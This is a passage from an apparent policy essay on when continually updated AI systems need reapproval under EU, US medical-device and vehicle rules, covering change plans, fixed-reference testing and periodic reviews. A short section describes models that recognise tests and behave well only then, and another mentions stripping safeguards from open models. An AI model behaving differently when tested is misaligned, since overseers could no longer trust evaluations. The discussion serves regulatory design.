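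Under the AI Act, a provider that retrains its system offline probably can't use the exception for systems that continue to learn, because recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Like CERRE, however, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on documenting fine-tuned models, reads the Act as exempting any retraining that the provider planned. Even when a system does learn automatically, its provider may know the limits within which it will drift but not the path it will take. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers it an open question whether the provider has then "foreseen" the drift, and notes that the Commission has not addressed it. A strict reader could object that Article 43(4) refers to *changes* that the provider has pre-determined, and that a limit is not a change.

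Replacing the model is the clearest case of substantial modification, though whether a change counts depends on a company's place in the supply chain. The Commission may still regard a general-purpose model as the same model after further training, while a hiring vendor that uses it may have a changed component and must judge the effect on its own compliance. CERRE raises the question of how the rules for models and the rules for systems interact but does not resolve it.

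Specialists disagree about whether using a system on a new group of people is a substantial modification. Ferrario and Hatherley count a changed target population as a change to the system's intended purpose, which would make it one. CERRE finds the law ambiguous if the use stays within one entry in Annex III. Ferrario and Hatherley list the changed population next to a wider clinical indication, which may explain the difference, because makers of medical products normally specify the patients. A hiring vendor may not have specified any group, which would leave it more freedom than a vendor that did, because a new group would change nothing it wrote down.

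Loosening the threshold is the smallest of the five changes and one of those the definitions treat most consistently. Suppose a hospital's ward monitor alerts nurses when a patient's estimated risk of deterioration passes 10%, and the manufacturer raises the threshold to 15% to reduce false alarms. The model stays the same, but patients with an estimated risk between 10% and 15% no longer trigger an alert. American and European device rules both clearly cover this change.

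### The shared core

A change of purpose nearly always requires a new assessment in regimes whose approvals name a purpose, because tests for one use may reveal little about another. For example, testing a hiring system on applicants for shop jobs gives little information about how it would assess accountants. The one-third rule is the main exception, because it depends only on compute.

Fewer regimes are lenient toward planned changes. The AI Act, American device law and Colorado's 2024 law are, and the proposed reform of EU device law would be. Carmakers get no such leniency, and a provider of a general-purpose model that announces a change in advance must still reassess it before release. But both get some relief when the existing evidence still applies. An authority can revise a vehicle's file without new tests, and a model that is "similarly safe" to an assessed one does not need outside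 evaluation. All the regimes require evidence that covers the changed version, and a change plan meets that requirement by setting the tests before the version exists.

A plan for future updates is weaker evidence than a test result when a regulator accepts it. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* points out that neither the AI Act nor the FDA's rules explicitly require a claim about how often future versions will fail. This omission matters more as updates accumulate. If each quarterly update independently has a 2% chance of passing its tests despite being seriously worse, a product that gets 20 updates over five years has about a one in three chance of at least one bad release. A regulator who would accept a 2% risk for one update might not accept a 33% risk for the whole plan.

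### Why the regimes differ

Some differences follow from what each regime protects. The FDA reviews effectiveness as well as safety, so it has reason to check even improvements, because doctors will rely on the new performance figures. Type approval protects road users from vehicles that fall short of technical requirements, so a car whose braking exceeds the requirement raises no issue as long as the original tests still describe the car accurately. Many systems in Annex III of the AI Act can harm people who never find out why they missed a job or a loan. Nobody can measure that harm on a test track, so the Act's trigger for a new assessment refers to a list of requirements on data, documentation, oversight and accuracy.

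This explanation doesn't work for medical devices. American and European rules protect patients from the same faulty tumour detectors, yet an American manufacturer can get retraining authorised in advance and a European one can't be sure of it. Differences between the institutions explain more here. One agency reviews every American retraining plan, while European lawmakers would have to trust many notified bodies to be equally strict.

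The other main influence is who holds the evidence. A test laboratory designated by the authority tests a new vehicle type, so the authority knows which results its approval rests on and can sensibly reopen the approval when those results go out of date. For an American device, the evidence about a change starts with the manufacturer. Section 807.87(g) of the federal rules (eCFR) requires a submission for a significantly changed device to include data showing that the manufacturer has considered the effects on safety and effectiveness, but the FDA receives those data only once the manufacturer has decided to submit. The rules partly make up for this with a deliberately strict test, under which a *possible* effect is enough to require a submission.

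Under the AI Act, the provider keeps most of the evidence, and a deployer that retrains a hiring tool may have almost none. Companies that fine-tune someone else's general-purpose model often know only how much compute they used, and the Commission based its threshold on that amount.

### Is "the same system" a technical fact?

Recital 128 not only requires a new assessment after a substantial modification but also treats the result as a new AI system. This raises the old philosophical puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after shipwrights have replaced every plank, one at a time. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act implicitly answers this question for AI.

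Ferrario, who also co-wrote *Update Opacity*, builds on a theory of artefacts by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas. They hold that two objects can be the same artefact despite different materials, as long as they have the same function and work in the way that their setting requires. Ferrario's version for AI has three elements:

- the system's function, such as ranking job applicants
- its trustworthiness profile, which is the set of requirements that define correct functioning
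- its trustworthiness level, a grade that combines measurements of those requirements.

A system stays the same between two dates if all three are the same on both dates. A small loss of accuracy matters only if it moves the system into another grade.

One of Ferrario's cases is an AI system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak hits older people hardest, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers also make their own changes. The provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment and some no longer trust it. On Ferrario's criteria, the new constraints and explanations altered the system's profile, so it is no longer the same system unless the provider had written the changes into its commitments beforehand and the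 system's grade has not fallen.

Under that exception, whether an updated system counts as new depends on what its provider documented. If hospitals A and B run identical software and receive identical updates, but only A's provider described the updates in its first assessment, then A still has its old system and B has a new one. The AI Act can produce this result too. Similarly, under American device law, whether an update needs a new clearance can depend on whether an authorised plan covers it.

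A company's documents largely determine whether a changed system must be approved again, but not entirely. A company can write down that accuracy will stay above 90%, but it doesn't control whether the retrained model meets that standard. That has to be established by testing.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a purely technical test. It identifies a system by a configuration digest, in effect a fingerprint of its exact set-up, and counts any change to the configuration as a substantial modification. An auditor could check this quickly, but even correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt could create a new system. The test makes more sense within the paper's wider scheme, where an approval is a statistical claim with a stated confidence and an expiry date, so renewal is routine. Vehicle law already separates having identical software from being the same for approval, using a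 register of exact software versions for the first and the RXSWIN for the second.

### Testing the argument against the regimes

Ferrario's account fits the AI Act well, but it ties reassessment to a loss of identity. Officials in other regimes can decide whether the evidence still covers a product without deciding whether it is still the same product. When an authority extends a steering approval after new tests, the car still belongs to the same type. A notified body can add a supplement to a device's existing certificate. The provider of a general-purpose model may have to redo its risk assessment after an update, even when the Commission considers the updated model the same model.

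Legal tolerance also differs from identity. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C, but two versions of a product can both be within tolerance of the approved version without being within tolerance of each other. For example, if a detector is approved at a sensitivity of 90% with a plan that tolerates three points either way, versions at 87% and 93% both remain within the approval. They are six points apart, so a direct switch from the better one to the worse would exceed the tolerance.

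Ferrario's grades avoid this problem by treating everything within a grade as the same, but this can make a small change matter more than a large one. In an illustration by Ferrario and Hatherley, the top grade begins at 90% accuracy. A fall from 99% to 91% would leave the system's identity intact, while a fall from 90.1% to 89.9% would not. A regulator could defend that cutoff as convenient, but it is hard to see how crossing it makes the system a different one.

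Combining several requirements into one grade is riskier. Ferrario worries that checking each requirement separately would cause needless reassessments, and he would tolerate a temporary decline in one if the others stayed high. But the AI Act's requirements apply separately, so excellent cybersecurity would not excuse a hiring tool that had become unfair to older applicants. A provider could define the grades so that a strength in one requirement could not offset a failure in another. Ferrario accepts, though, that the weights depend on the designer and the context, so the result would again depend on the provider's own documents. He would have providers declare and justify their choices in a standard format, which would at least let an authority compare them.

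His argument is strongest on a different question, which is when two systems in use at the same time count as the same. He imagines officials buying biometric systems for two airports from one vendor. Both systems use the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs much more. The officials consider them equivalent because passengers are queuing anyway, while the vendor calls the faster one a different product. To decide such cases, medical device makers can use substantial equivalence in America and a similar concept in the MDR, and vehicle authorities can use the concept of a vehicle type. The AI Act has no comparable test for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools.

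The gap has practical consequences. The provider in the triage case had licensed its system to twelve institutions, and if one copy harmed patients, an authority would need to know which others to examine. A vendor can also sell nearly identical hiring tools under several names, so that evidence of bias in one never reaches the buyers of the others. The 2026 amendments made the gap more important, because a vendor's exemption for an older tool can now depend on whether the units it sells later are the same "type and model".

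## Applying the definitions to continually updated foundation models

The legal tests for hiring tools, medical devices and cars all compare a changed product with an approved one. A company that updates a chat model every few weeks often has no approved version to compare with, and CERRE points out that the model has no single intended purpose. In one CERRE example, university lecturers use a general assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then mark the students' papers by hand. It is hard to say whether the lecturers have changed the assistant's purpose, because no assessment defined one.

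*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines which parts of Article 3(23) could apply to models as well as systems. It drops the purpose criterion and finds that whether a change affects compliance does not help decide when a model is new. It keeps the foresight criterion, since a provider could anticipate certain kinds and amounts of change and prepare compliance measures that cover them. According to the study, there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so any threshold is a policy choice.

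A reapproval rule for foundation models therefore needs another source for its baseline. It could use a change plan that limits how the model's behaviour may change, a trigger based on compute or capability, tests of each version against a fixed reference, or a periodic review of accumulated changes.

### A change plan that bounds behaviour

*Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) finds that the FDA's change plans do not fully account for models that users can fine-tune or prompt for many tasks. For a foundation model, it may be more useful to specify where behaviour will stay the same.

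*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) turns this idea into a test. Before training, the developer describes the inputs on which the update should change the model's decisions, such as medical questions, and publishes a hash of the description, a digital fingerprint that would expose any later edit. After training, the developer runs the old and new versions on the same requests and counts every decision that differs outside the declared inputs as leakage. The aim is to show, with a stated confidence, that leakage is below a limit such as 5%. The test doesn't require knowing the right answers, because it only compares the two versions. The developer must also report how much of its traffic the declared inputs cover, since declaring every input would reduce leakage to zero without limiting what the update could change.

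A limit on total change would not work, because a useful update has to change something. When Usama and Qadir fine-tuned a Qwen model on medicine, the intended changes alone affected 4.1% of all traffic.

Ordinary fine-tuning did badly on this test. When an update was trained for one subject or one policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared area. The medical update changed 9.9% of decisions on other subjects, yet accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, so a check of average scores would have passed it. Changes outside the declared area fell sharply once the training also rewarded the model for reproducing the old version's decisions on ordinary prompts. Updates trained this way met the 5% limit, and confirming this took between a few hundred and a few thousand requests. On one of the two main models, the extra training removed part of a small medical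 gain.

The method does not work for open-ended chat, which is how most people use these models. Grouping the same requests differently on the hardware changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an *unchanged* model's replies, two to four times the limit, so no update could pass. A regulator could apply such plans only where the output amounts to a decision, such as whether to refuse a request or tell a patient to see a doctor today, but that would still leave out much of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025.

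The limits also add up. If each update may change 5% of decisions outside its declared area, four updates may change 20% and twenty may change all of them. The limit then guarantees nothing unless the developer also compares the newest version with the first.

Pacchiardi and colleagues doubted in 2025 that anyone would soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour. Usama and Qadir measure leakage after training, so their work does not refute this. A developer with such a plan knows what it will have to show but cannot know in advance whether an update will pass.

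### Approving the retraining procedure

A regulator could also approve a company's retraining procedure and then trust the models it produces. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* proposes a document called a recipe card that could support this. A recipe is everything that determines the outcome of training apart from chance, including the base model, data, settings and software. Chance matters because the random starting values and the order of the data differ between runs, and some runs fail. One recipe for detecting false answers scored 0.88 on average against a required 0.70, but 12 of its 59 runs missed the requirement, so a regulator who looked only at the average would have approved a procedure that produces an inadequate model about one time in five.

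A recipe card lists how many runs the developer made, including discarded ones, and how many failed the requirement. If a recipe fails 10% of the time, the chance of 22 runs in a row without a failure is 0.9²², or just under 10%. So 22 runs without a failure give 90% confidence that the recipe fails at most 10% of the time. Showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 such runs, and at most 1% with 99% confidence takes 459.

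No developer will train a large foundation model 22 times for one release. The method is more practical for small fine-tuning jobs, since 59 runs on a model with 14 billion parameters took about 2.6 hours. The harder problem is that new data change the training procedure, so earlier test results may not apply. A procedure with no failures in 59 runs on question answering failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue. Retraining on next month's data is probably a milder change, but the developer cannot know how much milder without repeating the runs.

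Recipe cards look most useful for services that fine-tune one model for many customers. Each fine-tuning run costs little, and customers see only the model they receive, so they cannot tell whether the procedure usually works.

### Triggers based on compute or capability

The Commission's one-third rule for downstream modifiers is triggered by the amount of compute used in the modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two approaches a regulator can take to such rules. It can measure how far a model's behaviour has changed, using either its scores on a range of abilities or its answers to individual questions. Or it can use a proxy that is usually faster and cheaper to measure, such as the amount of compute or data used in the change. They don't propose a threshold for either approach. The European Commission (2025) says the series of studies that includes theirs informed its guidelines,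 which use a compute proxy.

Changes that involve no training do not set off a compute trigger. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) lists retrieval, in which the system fetches documents for the model to read before it answers, as one of these changes. If a clinical assistant gets a new edition of its medical guidelines every quarter, its advice can change four times a year while its parameters stay the same. The paper recommends that developers document such updates even where the law does not treat them as changes to the model.

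A capability trigger would catch some of these changes, but it can miss a change in how the model responds, and average scores can stay almost the same while many individual decisions change. A trigger set at a two-point change in accuracy would have missed the medical update that altered a tenth of the decisions on other subjects.

A compute threshold is still useful as a one-way trigger because even a small firm can calculate how much compute it uses. Crossing the threshold would always require a full assessment, but staying below it would not exempt a change that other evidence showed to be significant.

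Better proxies may be possible. Across 256 trained variants, Usama and Qadir found that leakage closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new models, a measure of how differently they spread their probabilities over the possible answers. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the variants identically. A developer can calculate the divergence without knowing the right answers. But the largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters, and most of the questions were multiple choice, so a regulator would want to see the result repeated on a frontier model.

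### Testing each version against a fixed reference

With a fixed reference, the developer compares each later version with one assessed version and releases it only if tests show that it is not meaningfully worse. Nobody then has to decide whether an updated model is "new".

Suppose the reference answers 90% of questions correctly and the regulator tolerates a loss of one percentage point. It accepts a 5% chance of passing a version that has lost the full point (the one-sided error), and it wants a version that is exactly as good as the reference to pass 80% of the time (the test's power). If the two versions answer separate sets of questions, each version needs

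n = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 11,100

independent questions. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Because the formula squares the tolerated loss, halving it quadruples the number of questions. Giving both versions the same questions makes the test more efficient, since only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong add noise.

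| Tolerated loss | Questions per version, separate sets | Questions, same set, if the versions differ on 5% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,800 | 770 |
| 1 point | 11,100 | 3,100 |
| 0.5 points | 44,500 | 12,400 |

Ten rewordings of one question do not count as ten independent questions. Multiple-choice tests of this size take little effort to run, but doctors grading written answers at five minutes each would need about 925 hours for 11,100 answers. AI models can grade much faster, although *LLM Judges as Raters* found that every update it examined changed how severely the models graded. At 80% power, one in five harmless updates also fails the test, or about ten a year for a developer that releases weekly.

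#### Why the reference must stay fixed

If the regulator compared each version with the one before, ten updates that each lost 0.9 points, always within the margin, would take accuracy from 90% to 81%. In practice, a test with 11,100 questions per version would stop more than nine in ten updates that bad, because the measured loss has to be smaller than the margin by more than the sampling error. But it would pass slightly more than half of the updates that lose 0.3 points, and a series of those could go unnoticed for a long time.

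*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this cumulative drift under the name "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval policies that did not control the error rate over a series of updates. Policies that controlled this error rate limited the drift and approved nearly as many beneficial changes.

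*EvalRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing and repairing foundation models, compares each repaired model with both the original version and the current one, as the FDA asks for in change plans. A repair must improve the faulty behaviour relative to the current version. Any harm to other behaviour must stay within a preset limit relative to both the current version and the original, which nobody may alter.

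The main objection to a fixed reference is that the world changes. Feng's methods assume a constant population, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such error control holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Questions written in 2026 may be a poor test of a model in 2029. The developer can replace the questions and keep the reference by comparing the old and new versions on the new questions, but it has to keep the old version in working order to do this.

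#### Lucky winners and rare failures

Developers usually train several candidates and release the one with the best score, which may have scored best only by luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined what happens when a developer accepts any update that scores better on the data used to choose it. On separate data, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were equal to or worse than the old model. The share was 38% to 64% for apparent gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points. A stricter gate, which tested each candidate on data not used to choose it and required a minimum gain, cut the share to 1.7% or less. These were conventional prediction models, so the exact figures may not carry over to language models. But a developer that releases every week will often see small gains, which are the most likely to come from luck.

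Rare, serious failures are harder to rule out, as Tesla's crash record showed. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 trials, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A service that receives a million similar requests a day could still give up to a thousand dangerous answers. Ruling out a rate above 0.001% with the same confidence would take about 300,000 trials of each version without a failure.

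#### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but some models can detect when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases, but recognises 95% of test cases and behaves perfectly in those. It would fail only 0.1% of test cases, and a test of 3,000 cases would have a 5% chance of finding no failures. A larger test would estimate the 0.1% rate more precisely, but would not reveal the 2% rate.

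Usama and Qadir propose running the new version on real traffic before it replaces the old one, which should make the test much harder for the model to recognise. This raises privacy questions, and it is difficult with AI agents because a test copy that sent real emails or moved real money could do harm.

### Periodic review of accumulated changes

CERRE proposes its periodic check on accumulated changes for high-risk systems, but the check is even more useful for AI agents built on foundation models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that the Blue Guide's test assumes a distinct event such as a software patch. An agent that builds up memories or finds new ways to combine its tools can change gradually without any release, so a rule that applies only to new versions would miss these changes.

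To make such changes visible, the paper recommends that providers save the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, monitor its behaviour against the assessed baseline, and have a written procedure for deciding when a deviation is a substantial modification. Without the saved records and monitoring, nobody could distinguish drift from the normal randomness of an agent's behaviour. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. It also finds that nobody has published adequate methods for evaluating drift in systems of several agents, so some providers could not comply.

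Six-monthly reviews find problems late. If a harmful update is equally likely to arrive at any time, it will have been in use for three months on average before the next review, and a developer with weekly releases will have shipped 26 versions between reviews. However, reviews are mainly for changes too slow for anyone to notice within days, unlike the faults of the April 2025 update, which users and OpenAI noticed almost at once.

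Unlike the six-monthly model reports under the EU code of practice, the review would have to compare the model with the original baseline. Regulators could reduce the compliance burden by scheduling reviews according to how much the model has changed, with a stable model reviewed once a year and a fast-changing one every quarter.

### How one update spreads through a hospital

Besides the surgical risk score (system A) and the ward monitor (system C), CERRE's hospital uses two more AI systems, each from a different vendor. System B suggests anaesthetic doses and is more cautious with patients A rates as high-risk. System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, based partly on C's estimates of which patients will deteriorate.

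CERRE's example starts with a change by A's own vendor, but the problem is harder if the change starts further upstream. Suppose A uses a foundation model to read doctors' notes, and the supplier replaces that model with a new version under the same name, while the vendors of A, B, C and D change nothing. The new version is better at recognising when an old diagnosis no longer matters, so A moves 120 of every 1,000 patients over 80 out of the high-risk group. B then suggests less cautious doses for them, and C gives them looser alarm settings. If 15% of these 120 patients later have readings between the tight and the loose setting, 18 who would have triggered an alarm will not. If C's estimates also shift, D may free up the patients' beds sooner.

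*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a check that A's vendor could use. The vendor keeps a fixed set of test cases, covering its main tasks and past failures, and runs them automatically whenever the supplier, model version, prompts or document collection changes. The wording of the answers may differ, but new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive information or more bias count as failures.

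This could show that A still works, or even works better, but not how its new ratings affect B and C, whose vendors validated them on the old ones. Only the hospital runs all four systems together, so it would have to replay past patients' records through the whole chain before accepting an update, and few hospitals have the staff for that. The vendors could help by stating the range and mix of ratings on which they validated their products. A simple monitor could then warn the hospital if A's ratings no longer matched that range and mix. CERRE leaves open who would be responsible.

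### Fixed versions, retirement dates and notices

Companies can test an upstream change only if they know about it before it reaches their product. The simplest solution is for the supplier to offer fixed versions, so that customers can test a new version while still using the old one.

Suppliers eventually retire old versions, which can leave a device maker without a cleared product. If the maker needs eight weeks to test a replacement model and then waits the median 151 days for a new 510(k), it needs almost seven months' notice. A reapproval rule for foundation models should therefore require suppliers to keep old versions available to customers in regulated industries for at least as long as reapproval takes. But an unchanged version keeps its faults, so the supplier also needs a way to warn those customers about newly discovered dangers.

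The AI Act barely addresses such notices. CERRE adds that a supplier with many customers may find it difficult or even impossible to monitor how they all use its system, so the supplier may not know whom to warn.

#### When to tell the people who use the system

Doctors and other users need a different kind of notice. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a numerical rule for the problem they call update opacity. When a system goes into use, the provider records measurements such as accuracy and robustness. It repeats them after each update and tells users once the total difference from the original measurements passes a threshold. With a threshold of five points, three updates that each moved the measurements two points in the same direction would lead to a notice after the third, although none would have done so alone.

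Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or keep monitoring. After eight months the provider retrains it because the hospitals' scanners have new firmware. Overall performance improves slightly and the system stays within its approval, but it now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients. They propose putting a short notice in the interface, with a summary one tap away and a full record for auditors. Otherwise, a doctor who did not know about the change might misjudge a patient four days later. The provider could prove that the system was within its approval, and the hospital could prove that it had trained its staff, but neither could prove that the doctor knew about the change.

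The rule needs an adjustment for products that are updated often. It always measures change from the first day of use, so once a product passes the threshold, every later update would trigger another notice, however small the update. Restarting the measurement after each notice would solve this, and is reasonable because users have had a chance to adjust by then. The safety tests should still measure from the first day of use.

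The supplier of a foundation model cannot write such a notice itself, because it does not know whether the reader is a stroke doctor or a student. But it can publish its measurements for each version, and the company that builds the stroke tool can work out what they mean for doctors.

### Urgent safety fixes

If a model starts giving dangerous advice to suicidal users, people could die during the weeks spent testing a fix. The safest emergency change is often to return to the last assessed version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because the evidence for that version already exists. A rule could allow this at any time without a new assessment.

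Sometimes the old version has the same fault, so the developer has to release a new one. A sensible rule would allow this immediately if the change is narrow and easy to reverse. The developer would tell the regulator the same day and complete a full assessment within a fixed period, such as 30 days, after which the permission would lapse. A company could abuse the rule by calling every launch urgent, but a public record of each use would make that easy to see.

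Even urgent changes need quick automated tests. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused more requests but no more of the dangerous ones, and xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic posts to a change in instructions alone. *EvalRx* puts every repair through the same tests and requires a person to approve any repair that produces a new set of model parameters.

### Models that anyone can change

Almost everyone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy of an open model stays far below the Commission's one-third threshold, but their changes can still have wide effects. Usama and Qadir audited ten publicly available fine-tuned models and, as in their own medical update, found changes outside the intended subject that a test of average accuracy would miss.

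Nobody could enforce a rule that required reapproval for every copy of a model, and most copies do not need it. It makes more sense to base the duty on how a model is used, so that a company that puts a modified model into a hiring tool or a medical device must assess the result. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems already work roughly like this, but they do little about harm outside regulated products, such as when someone removes a model's safeguards and uses it to write malware. The best time to prevent that is before the first release, when the developer can still test how easily others could remove the safeguards and decide not to publish the model.

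Open models also have an advantage for reapproval. A hospital can keep using the exact version it tested for as long as it likes, and outside researchers can compare a modified copy with the original years later. If a model exists only on its supplier's servers, both become impossible once the supplier deletes it.

### Who could review weekly releases

Ten developers each releasing a new version every week would produce 520 versions a year. If the 36 staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit each worked 220 days a year and did nothing else, they could spend about 15 working days of one person's time on each version. That is less than the 20 business days that the EU code of practice suggests for evaluating most systemic risks. A law that required officials to approve every release would either end weekly releases or turn approval into a formality.

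Developers could run the routine tests automatically and send versions that cross a trigger to independent evaluators. Officials would then audit the testing process, much as vehicle authorities audit a carmaker's update system, and repeat the tests for a random sample of releases. Suppose 5 of a developer's 52 releases in a year had faulty test results. If officials rechecked 5 releases at random, they would have a 41% chance of picking at least one faulty one. Rechecking 10 would raise the chance to about 67%. The developer would have to keep every version it had released, including those in use for only a week.
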